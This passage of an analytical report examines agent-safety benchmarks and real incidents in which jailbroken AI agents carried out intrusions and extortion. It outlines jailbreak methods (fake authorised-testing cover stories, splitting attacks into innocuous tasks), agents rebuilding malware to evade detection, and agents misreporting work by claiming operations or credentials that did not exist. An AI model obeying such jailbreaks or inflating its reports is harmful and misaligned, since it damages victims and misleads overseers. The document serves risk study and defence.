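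LITMUS sorts its results by what the reply claimed and what happened on the computer. The table gives the figures for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Dangerous operation carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Reply confirms that the agent did it | 37.5% | 4.9% |
| Reply does not confirm it | 3.2% | 54.5% |

The left-hand column adds up to 40.64%, the share of dangerous operations that the agent carried out. A tester who read only the replies would have missed about one in thirteen of those operations and raised false alarms about the 4.9% where nothing had happened. Zhang and colleagues describe the 3.2% as verbal refusals, but their scoring rule also counts replies in which the agent agreed without confirming that it had finished, so the true share of refusals followed by action may be lower.

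The 40.64% comes from 117 direct requests with no attack added, so it isn't a jailbreak success rate either. An administrator might have good reason to make some of these requests, such as stopping the service that allows remote logins. LITMUS also includes six attack versions of each request, for a total of 819 cases. There are two versions for each of three attack types: jailbreak rhetoric, skill injection and entity wrapping. Only jailbreak rhetoric is a user's jailbreak in the narrow sense.

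Jailbreak rhetoric had opposite effects on two models tested on a second agent platform, Hermes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 47% of the direct requests but less than 2% of those with jailbreak rhetoric, apparently because the rhetoric made the danger more obvious. DeepSeek V3.2's rate rose from 76% to between 79% and 84%. Skill injection raised Claude's rate to about 64%, so resistance to one type of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

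SafeClawBench, by Tian and colleagues, divides failure into three stages. A model may agree to the harmful goal, leave evidence of harm in its output (such as a protected password) or do harm in a sandbox. They tested five models on 600 cases. Without protective instructions, the models agreed in 840 of 3,000 runs, and 504 of those runs contained evidence of harm. In separate sandbox runs of the same cases, 124 of 3,000 ended in harm. Counting every agreement as harm would therefore have greatly overstated the harm.

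Across all four sets of instructions, the sandbox recorded 347 harms. The text check was almost useless for predicting them, since harm occurred in 3.1% of the cases where the model had agreed in text and 2.9% of the cases where it had not. Of the 347 harms, 291 (84%) came in cases where the model had passed the text check. That is about the share we would expect if the two results were unrelated, because the models passed the check in 85% of all cases.

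The text and sandbox tests used separate model calls with different prompts and tools, so the 291 cases don't show a model refusing and acting in the same run. And most of the attacks involved planted instructions or the agent's memory rather than a dishonest user.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that an agent's actions can contradict its words because safety training mostly rewards refusals in text, while a partly separate process inside the model selects tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested part of this idea in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches web pages, and found that 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

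They then trained the models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for about 95% or more of legitimate requests. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so their results are weak evidence about refusal. This is early evidence, with only one training run per model, but it suggests that safety in text sometimes carries over to actions, though not reliably.

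### How a test can mislead

Avoiding tools can make a model look more discerning than it is. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's misuse runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tool at all in 74% of the runs, and those runs automatically count as safe. It used a tool in about 26 of every 100 runs and avoided a forbidden call in only about 6 of those 26. Among runs that used any tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls in between 11% and 24%.

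The researchers conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from following policy better. That conclusion seems too strong. A model that recognises a harmful request ought to stop before it calls any tool, so leaving out the runs without tool calls removes its best refusals. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, which gave a model little chance to use a tool and still pass. Measuring how much legitimate work Claude completed would settle the question. The researchers report that Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate runs, but a model that used no tools would get the same score.

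DeepSeek V3.2 is a clearer example of tool avoidance distorting a safety score. When the instructions encouraged tool use, its share of safe runs rose from 21% to 50%, but its share of runs with no tool call also rose, unexpectedly, from 7% to 35%.

A model can also do harm without calling a tool, by answering from what it already knows. Nawal and colleagues therefore split the chance of a harmful answer in two:

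> P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral-7B called the web tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, and gave a harmful answer every time it did. When it didn't call the tool, it still answered harmfully 64.5% of the time. Overall, it gave harmful answers to about 67% of the requests (0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645). Counting only the harmful answers that followed a tool call would give 7.8%.

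Inability can also look like safety. In Wang and colleagues' risky tasks, with a neutral reminder to review the remaining work, Llama-3.1-8B took the unauthorised action in 66 of 760 cases and Qwen3.6-27B in 68 of 768, or about 9% each. But Qwen completed 60% of the legitimate tasks, while Llama completed only 4%. Llama's low rate of unauthorised actions is probably due in large part to its failure to complete most tasks, and a more capable model that was just as prone to risky actions could be more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that called this "security through incompetence". In 4.9% of LITMUS runs, the agent reported an operation that had not happened, and these may also be cases of inability that looks like safety.

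**Mock tools** can give different results from a real system. The mock tools in Cartagena and Teixeira's study returned all their data on request, with no login or permission check. The study therefore measures what a model attempts, and overstates the damage where an owner has limited the agent's permissions.

In one run, Claude correctly described the request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning, but decided it could leave enforcement to the tools' own access controls. It then requested four secrets from a live system. A check blocked the requests, but an owner without such controls would have lost the secrets.

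The agent platform also affects the result. In LITMUS, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 58% of the direct requests on OpenClaw and 34% on Hermes, while Qwen3.6-plus carried out 56% on OpenClaw and 76% on Hermes. A published score for a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent an owner plans to use.

**One-shot attackers** are easier to resist than real ones, who can keep trying and combine methods. Cartagena and Teixeira gave the model one user message per run. The simulated user in LITMUS can answer the agent's questions, such as whether it is sure, but doesn't try a new approach after a refusal. When Kumar's team used jailbreak techniques developed for chatbots, their GPT-4o browser agent ended up attempting all 100 harmful tasks.

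An average failure rate of 5% might mean that every attack scenario works one time in twenty, or that one scenario in twenty works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds such a scenario can rely on it. A damage estimate should therefore use the worst scenario's failure rate after a stated number of tries, as well as the average.

Scoring tool calls one at a time can also miss harm that results from several calls together. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier work in which calls that each looked harmless formed harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%. Their own scoring would miss such a sequence. Comparing the computer's state before and after would catch it only if the tester knew which combined effect to look for.

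### What safety instructions and enforcement change

Safety instructions are easy to add and often make a large difference. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, adding three sentences to the standing instructions raised the share of runs without a forbidden tool call for all six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 80% to 95%, and GPT-5.2 from 31% to 73%. A tester who leaves out the instructions an agent will have when deployed could badly misjudge its risk.

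Zhang and colleagues required an agent to state the concrete effect of each action, and whether it was harmful, before acting. The share of dangerous operations carried out fell from 41% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 72% to 18% with DeepSeek V3.2. In the ten cases that involved sending something to the outside world, it fell from 70% and 97%, respectively, to zero. All the cases were harmful, so the experiment didn't measure how much legitimate work the requirement would block.

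The effect of a reminder to check for harm varied much more between models in Wang and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action in 671 cases after a neutral reminder, and it still did so in 651 of those cases when given the safety reminder instead. Qwen3.6-27B took the action in 68 cases after the neutral reminder, but in only 8 of those after the safety reminder.

The safety reminder hardly changed the total number of legitimate tasks that Mistral-Small-24B completed. The model failed 98 that it had completed with the neutral reminder, which the researchers call "collateral loss", but their full results also show 99 that it completed only with the safety reminder. A test of side effects should count both the tasks lost and the tasks gained.

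Enforcement, where software blocks forbidden calls whatever the model decides, had a different effect. Cartagena and Teixeira's check also removed personal data from tool results. Under neutral instructions, it reduced the share of runs that leaked data by 6 (Claude) to 31 (GLM-4.7) percentage points. It had no detectable effect on attempts, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. This is expected, because the model doesn't learn that the check exists until the check blocks something. Uchibeke found the same pattern in a simulated bank.

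An owner can use the rate of attempted harm to get an idea of what would happen if a permission or cap failed, and the rate of completed harm to see how well those limits work. A monitor can also act on blocked attempts before any damage occurs.

### Whether one jailbreak carries over to later tasks

If one successful jailbreak made an agent obedient from then on, an attacker would need to succeed only once. There is some reason to expect a jailbreak to affect later requests in the same conversation, because the scaffold usually resends the earlier messages to the model with every query. The evidence that this makes later actions more dangerous is weak and varies by model.

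Wang and colleagues paused agents after they had done part of their authorised work. They left the jailbreak text in the conversation in half of the cases and replaced it with harmless text of similar length in the other half. They counted how often each agent took the unauthorised action after both the neutral reminder and the safety reminder. Mistral-Small-24B did so in 50 of 380 cases with the jailbreak text and 7 of 380 without it. Gemma-3-12B did so in 65 of 384 cases with the text and 23 of 384 without it.

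Only these two of the eight models took more unsafe actions with the leftover jailbreak text than without it. Llama-3.1-8B had 12 cases either way, and the other five models had fewer with the text. The researchers treat these differences as descriptive and don't estimate how much could be due to chance. All eight were open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

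The experiment put the jailbreak text and the unauthorised request in the same user message, with only some routine steps before the agent reached the risky one. It therefore also can't show that a jailbreak on Monday makes the bookkeeper's agent less safe on a new task on Tuesday, when a fresh conversation would normally start without the old text.

Memory is a more plausible way for harm to carry over between sessions, because an agent may save a harmful instruction and read it again later. In Tian and colleagues' tests without protective instructions, models went along with 54% of attempts to plant something harmful in memory. Of the 272 runs in which a model agreed, 251 contained evidence of harm, mostly an attempt to store the harmful content. But this part of the benchmark examined the model's output and did not test the agent in a later session. As a precaution, testers can include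 memory when they record and reset the agent's state, then start a new session to see whether its behaviour has changed.

### How far newer models supersede these scores

None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Mythos 5. Developers publish more recent safety results with their models, partly in reports called system cards.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by almost four-fifths. OpenAI adds in its safety overview that the improvement holds over longer runs, which is important for agents. Both results suggest that an estimate based on GPT-5.2 would be too pessimistic for an agent that uses Astra.

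However, a refusal rate can't be compared directly with the 40.64% in LITMUS, which counts changes on a computer. To judge the damage from an agent with a 91.5% refusal rate, an owner would also need to know how many of the refusals came with a forbidden tool call, and how many of the remaining 8.5% led to a working attack.

OpenAI also tested how models behave on very difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. The test examines actions, but it measures whether a model oversteps the limits of its task, so a model could do well on it and still obey a dishonest user who sets no limits.

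In Anthropic's tests, newer models were not always safer. Claude Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. In separate tests of single harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions on Anthropic's chat site improved the results, much as safety instructions did in Cartagena and Teixeira's study. A firm that builds its own agent has to supply such instructions itself.

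The older scores are therefore poor estimates for the newest closed models, but they are still useful for open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3.2, which developers can't withdraw.

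## Comparing the estimate with attacks that have happened

Laboratory tests measure what an agent does when a researcher asks it to misbehave. Since August 2025, Anthropic and several security firms have described what agents did for criminals and spies, in enough detail to compare the attacks with the loss formula. Their reports give fairly good information about how fast attacks spread and how many organisations they reached, but poor information about the money involved.

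In most of these attacks, the attacker ran the agent. Unlike the bookkeeper's agent, it began with no access to the victim's mailbox or bank account, and it gained access by finding passwords and unpatched software. The victims' login security and software updates therefore limited what the agent could do, as permissions and spending caps do for an agent that a firm runs itself.

### One criminal and 17 organisations

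Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal jailbroke the agent with standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing.

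Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks. It disguised malware to hide it from security software. It sorted the stolen data, which included patient information, bank details and documents under US arms-export controls. Then it read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

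The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic also mentions demands above $500,000. If all 17 organisations had received a demand in that range and paid it, the criminal would have made between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid. Payment wouldn't have undone the damage, since the victims had only the criminal's promise to delete the data.

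Anthropic's accounts don't make clear how much the criminal decided for himself. In August, the company wrote that Claude Code made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. In November, when it compared the case with a newer one, it wrote that people had been "very much in the loop". Both could be true if he set the direction and left many of the choices to the agent, but neither is precise enough to base an estimate on. The August report also uses simulated examples rather than real transcripts, and doesn't explain how Anthropic found the criminal. The company banned his accounts and began work on a classifier for this kind of activity.

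### GTG-1002 and the 90% figure

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers the newer case. The company calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

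In this attack too, the users jailbroke Claude. They posed as staff of security firms doing defensive tests, and their scaffold split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude mapped the targets' systems, found weaknesses, tested stolen credentials, moved from machine to machine and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and decided when to start breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to keep.

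In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. One reviewer could keep six tasks like the first going at once, even with the shortest task time and the longest review time. That helps explain how the group could work on so many targets at the same time.

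Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It doesn't define a unit of work, so the share depends on what we count. An agent that performs several operations a second will account for almost all of the operations, but the people made much more than 10 to 20% of the decisions that determined whether a break-in went ahead.

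Some outside experts were sceptical from the start. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could search for in their logs. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get models to follow instructions so well when the same models often frustrate other users.

Beaumont's criticism was fair, because without indicators nobody outside Anthropic could check much of the account. Anthropic did list indicators for several groups in its September 2026 report. Tentler's objection looks weaker than it did, since outside firms have now recovered records of agents working through long attacks with little supervision. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important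 discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Anthropic doesn't give a start date or the amount of data taken. There is some evidence that the group passed its access to other teams. If so, banning the accounts wouldn't have ended the harm.

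### Mailboxes, messages and one supplier's customers

Anthropic's September 2026 report uses the name GTG-20006 for the Russian espionage group that stole whole mailboxes. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which earlier public reporting had described. It found that GTG-20006 had targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to its own device, turned off read receipts so the owners wouldn't notice, and exported conversations in bulk. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from a technology authority in North Africa.

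Claude ran much of this through automated workflows. It registered web addresses for deceptive emails, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got past Claude's refusals, but the case seems to count as misuse by the user. The evidence is a little better than for GTG-1002, because Microsoft had separately described one of the methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026.

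GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several clusters of criminals, probably affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. One affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all of the work. It broke into an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft accounts at over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

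That comes to about one set of tokens a minute, but the rate is misleading because someone who copies a database of tokens gets many at once. The theft was so large because many organisations had trusted the same supplier with their data. About 200 of them lost data through one break-in there, and better security on their own computers wouldn't have prevented it. The bookkeeper's inventory should therefore include suppliers that hold her firm's data or tokens for its accounts, even though she can't limit what their systems do.

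Anthropic's evidence about the rest of GTG-50014's activity is uneven. At a technology provider, the criminals copied more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a ransom. At an airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records but may not have copied them all. For an energy company, Anthropic reports only the criminals' claim that they could control the car chargers in customers' homes.

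People in these groups often gave the agents a broad goal without understanding the victim's systems. They handled the extortion and sales themselves. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he had also extorted. Some of the attacks used AI keys stolen from victims, so GTG-50014 involves both direct misuse by users and stolen access.

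### A novice with two commercial agents

*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a beginner had breached 14 companies with agents doing the routine work, but had left serious gaps in his own work. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) similarly says that AI lowers the skill that hacking requires but doesn't cover up all of the hacker's mistakes.

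Claude and Codex are both hosted services, so this was probably misuse by the user, although a stolen account would look much the same from outside. The case is good evidence that someone with little skill can now get into several companies, but it gives little information about the damage, because "breached" can mean anything from reading one file to copying every customer record.

### Two jailbroken agents outside the large US laboratories

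Two attacks that came to light in November 2026 ran on Flash, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so no American AI company could have seen the requests.

Malbear Labs found the first during a routine search for folders left open on the internet. One was an attacker's working directory, which contained more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports. Malbear called the campaign Operation Snowball. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agent spent over two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations whose systems it hosted. The jailbreak prompt was about 78,000 characters long, and the transcripts contained no refusals.

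The operator wrote in Chinese, usually briefly. He gave the agent a range of network addresses to attack, put three machines off-limits, asked about its list of weaknesses and otherwise sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". Malbear did not connect him to any state. The agent changed its approach without being told to when security software blocked it, and wrote a replacement when the software blocked one of its tools.

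The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory of user accounts. The agent also reported reaching subscribers' billing records and a database with millions of patient records, but these claims are much less certain. Malbear's post doesn't say whether anyone checked them with a victim, how much data left the network, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations.

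The low estimate of the damage should include the stolen credentials but not the patient records. The high estimate should include both, and the patient records would probably account for most of it.

The second attacker was a French speaker whom the security firm SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises SOCRadar's first findings, which came from a server the attacker had left open. In nine days he gave his agent 1,801 orders in plain language, and it sent 5,779 requests to its model. The records contain only 41 refusals.

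This agent was less independent than Snowball's. Its operator gave about 200 orders a day, and each led to only about three requests to the model. He had little skill and at times couldn't find his own output files. The agent wrote the programs for scanning, breaking in and copying data.

SOCRadar closely examined 14 of the attacker's more than 50 targets. The agent fully breached two and partly breached three. Four resisted, and it only gathered information about the other five. It took an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from town halls. One-time login codes stopped 11 scripts, and none of the 49 bank systems it found accepted connections from unapproved addresses.

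A week later, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) added evidence from the server the agent had run on. The agent had taken over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a program companies use to look at their own databases. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) reports that the agent had tried 19,979 servers, so about 5.5% of the attempts succeeded. The agent also gained full control of a United Nations office's video-conferencing gateways in Kenya and of a French local authority's login system.

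The recorded bill for the model was about $27, or 2.5 cents for each server. That excludes the operator's time and the cost of the computers, at least one of which he had hijacked. His known income from fraud also looks small. He sent 7,647 emails about a fake Belgian tax fine and captured at least seven payment cards, about one for every 1,100 emails. Selling the stolen data may have earned him more.

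The second server also showed that the operation lasted longer than SOCRadar had first concluded. The operator was still giving orders on 25 November, and a scheduled job was still running the day after. SOCRadar had put the end at 14 November, when the agent lost its API key.

Both cases involved a jailbreak by the user and should not be counted as uses of open-weight models without refusals, even though DeepSeek releases many of its models with open weights. BabidiGhost's agent needed an API key, so at least for a time somebody else hosted its model and could have noticed the misuse.

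### The cases in terms of the loss formula

The table sets the seven cases against the terms of the formula. A question mark means that there is no dependable public figure.

| Case | Speed | Victims | Reach of the access gained | Time until stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 organisations | About 17 victims in a month | At least 17, "potentially" | Login systems, databases, financial records | About a month or longer |
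| GTG-1002 | Several operations a second at its peak | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Internal databases and services | Start unknown; bans over ten days |
| GTG-20006 | ? | More than 20 organisations targeted | Mail from at least eight organisations; WhatsApp accounts | ? |
| GTG-50014, supplier breach | Over 2,100 token sets in about 34 hours | Roughly 200 customers of one supplier | Accounts at more than 40 companies | ? |
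| The novice | ? | 14 companies | ? | ? |
| Operation Snowball | ? | One telecom provider and 13 hosted organisations attacked | Dozens of credential sets | More than two weeks; no known intervention |
| BabidiGhost | 1,093 servers in four weeks, about 39 a day | 1,093 servers, plus others | The databases connected to each server | At least 40 days |

In the earlier invented example, somebody stopped the bookkeeper's agent after three hours. That looks optimistic, since all three of these attacks with a known duration lasted for weeks. But an attacker can do damage within minutes. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), an attacker using a tool called CyberStrikeAI put hidden back doors on three of an internet provider's servers within 13 minutes. It isn't clear that this attack involved a jailbreak, but a jailbroken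 agent could presumably work just as fast.

If an agent can do most of its damage within a few hours and nobody notices for two weeks, detecting the attack after one week instead would prevent little of that damage. Faster detection helps only if it comes before the theft is finished. Limits already in place when the attack begins, such as login codes or a token that opens one customer's account instead of two hundred, seem more dependable.

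The rate of actions is also a poor guide to the number of victims. If BabidiGhost's agent had tried the same 19,979 servers ten times as fast, it would still have found only about 1,093 that it could take over. When the attacker supplies the agent, the "permitted number" in the formula is roughly the number of systems with a weakness that the agent can use. The 5.5% applies to servers that were running one program and that the agent had already selected, so it is not a firm's yearly chance of an attack.

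No row gives the loss per action, because companies seldom publish what a break-in cost them and the attackers' records usually end once the data is stolen. A firm can use these cases to correct an estimate's assumptions about reach and time, but it still has to work out for itself what losing a mailbox or customer list would cost.

None of the seven depended mainly on planted instructions, though Anthropic describes one group that used them. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system and so obtained the system's credentials. The group then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It was trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed.

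### Old weaknesses, cheap labour and human decisions

The attackers mostly got in through weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. Snowball's agent entered through a flaw that the software's maker had fixed in August, then used other flaws first catalogued in 2020 and 2013. The patient database it reported reaching still had its default password. SOCRadar found no previously unknown flaws in BabidiGhost's attacks. Most of GTG-50014's intrusions began with stolen credentials.

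The same was true of a criminal who worked with the ransomware group Rhysida and used an AI coding agent for parts of the job. He got in through leaked remote-access passwords that needed no second login step, default passwords, or an unpatched program, according to findings from the security firm CloudSEK reported in ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* (2026). Similarly, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked intrusions in which autonomous agents used standard tools, and found that the agents left distinctive traces (*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*).

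Some attackers look for or use undocumented flaws, and this may become more common. Anthropic found that a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, used agents to look for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one workflow produced more than a dozen candidate flaws in a month. The hacktivist who poisoned a victim's backups had entered at least four websites through an undocumented flaw. A firm that installs every update is much safer from an operator like BabidiGhost than from attackers like these.

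An agent makes each attempt cheaper, so one person can attack far more targets. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies while a security researcher watched. At a few thousand dollars in total, the attacks cost a few tens of dollars per company, little enough to make even small firms worth attacking.

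More attempts don't always bring much more money. Trend Micro found the exposed files of a lone operator who used AI to run an influence campaign and also broke into websites. He cracked 29 administrator accounts, infiltrated one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro concluded that AI expands an operation but doesn't guarantee large-scale success. The reported totals don't show whether the AI or the man emptied the wallet, so this isn't a confirmed case of a jailbroken agent spending a victim's money.

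In nearly all of the well-documented cases, people still chose the targets and handled the proceeds. Anthropic found the same division of labour across the operations in its September 2026 report. But choosing a target can now involve very little. Snowball's operator supplied a range of addresses, and the criminal behind the 17 extortions attacked whatever his scans found. Claude also proposed the ransoms, but a person still had to own the wallet that would receive them.

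Google has described a fully automated attack. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, and that tools like it give up stealth for speed. If Google is right, an attack no longer needs anyone to approve its steps. Hackers still ran the system for their own purposes, so "fully automated" does not mean that the agent decided to commit a crime.

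Even so, an owner who assumes an attacker will always pause for a person to review the next step could badly underestimate how quickly actions will happen.

### How far to trust an incident report

An AI company can see the requests and tool results that pass through its service, but it usually can't see the victim's computers. Anthropic says in its report on GTG-1002 that it can see only how Claude was used. It may therefore know what the attackers asked for but not be sure what they got.

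The company that published the GTG-1002 report also has an interest in how the attack is described. A dramatic attack shows that its model is powerful and its investigators are good, and the report recommends AI for cyber defence. But the report also admits that the model's refusals failed, which reflects badly on the company. Security firms have a similar interest in describing attacks as dramatic, since most of them sell protection against what they describe. These interests don't make the reports false, but they are a reason to give more weight to counts and transcripts than to words like "unprecedented".

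The published cases aren't a fair sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, so its selection may exaggerate how serious a typical case is. Security firms found the Snowball, BabidiGhost, Rhysida and Trend Micro attackers because all four had left their own files exposed. More careful attackers wouldn't be found this way, so the firms' evidence may exaggerate how clumsy these attackers usually are.

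An agent's own account of its success needs particular caution. Claude invented results for GTG-1002, and BabidiGhost's agent did so at least once, which is why SOCRadar counted only the damage that it could support with evidence. In the LITMUS tests, too, an agent sometimes reported operations that had not happened. Four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, help to sort the claims in a report:

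1. The agent states that it succeeded, as with Snowball's patient records.
2. A log contains what the tool returned, as with the credentials in Snowball's transcripts.
3. Investigators find the stolen data in the attacker's hands or on a public site, as with GTG-50014's technology provider.
4. The victim, or someone who has examined the victim's systems, confirms the loss.

Hardly any of the damage in these cases is backed by public evidence of the fourth kind. Anthropic told affected organisations about GTG-1002, for example, but its report contains no confirmation from them. A cautious estimate could base its lower figure on the second and third kinds of evidence and use the agent's own claims only for the upper figure.

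More news coverage seldom improves the evidence. *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) fairly qualifies the claim about millions of patient records with "reportedly" but does not confirm it. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) likewise attributes the claim about 200 customers to Anthropic. At least three outlets covered the novice's attacks on 14 companies, but one of the articles, *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026), traces the story to "a new report", so the three are better treated as one piece of evidence.

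Early figures can also be too low. SOCRadar's first BabidiGhost findings covered nine days and more than 50 targets, but evidence from a second server showed at least 40 days of activity and over a thousand compromised machines. A firm that uses a recent incident to set its "time until stopped" should check whether investigators have since revised the dates, because the first report may cover only the part of the attack they had found by then.

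## Judging whether early misuse leads to later crime

Most of these attacks were discovered only once they were well under way. People often hope that minor misuse of AI, such as a first jailbreak or a request for help with malware, will give an earlier warning. That hope can rest on any of three claims, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
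|---|---|
| Escalation: the same person goes from minor misuse to serious crime | Records that follow individuals over time, including those who stop |
| Spread: a method first seen in one group reaches others | Dated sightings in separate groups, and signs of how the method travelled |
| Preparation: attackers build and test their tools before they attack | The order of events within single operations, and a count of preparations that led to nothing |

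Studying only known criminals can make a warning sign seem much more predictive than it is. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 users later commit serious crimes with it, and 80 of those 100 began with a minor jailbreak. If 5,000 other users also tried a minor jailbreak but never committed a serious crime with the agent, then only 80 of the 5,080 people who tried one, or 1.6%, went on to serious crime. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones.

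### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match each user's actions to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the version of the catalogue then in use.

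Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Claude helped 574 users (69%) develop attack capabilities, nearly always malware, and 84% used it for some form of evasion. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

Between the first six months and the second, looking up the user accounts on a system, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12%, and phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malware) fell by 8.6%. The median account used 16 techniques in both periods.

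Risk ratings changed much more, with the share of accounts rated medium risk or above rising from 33.5% to 56.1%. This is a little odd, given how modest the changes in technique were. One possible reason is that many accounts were close to the line between low and medium, so a small rise in their scores moved a lot of them across it.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches used 11 months of the same data, covering 793 malicious users. According to the security blog jcmunera, fewer than 1% of them (at most seven) were rated high or critical, so almost all of those rated "medium or above" were rated medium.

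### Why the risk score adds instead of multiplying

The ratings come from Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which ranges from 0 to 100. It combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact.

Security teams traditionally estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplication makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one of these factors fails, and a zero for any factor makes the product zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, including those where a factor is missing or unknown. In one of their examples, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give a risk of zero because the beginner has no harmful intent. It would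 also give zero for somebody who has deliberately built working malware but has no known victim yet.

Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1 and has equal weight (the weights are invented). The malware builder gets 0.8 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them and rescaling gives 57 out of 100.

Because the scores are sums, someone who has harmed nobody can get a high score. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The 56.1% is therefore not the share of users who went on to commit a crime, and it can't serve as the probability of an attack in an estimate of expected loss.

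### What the rise in risk can and cannot establish

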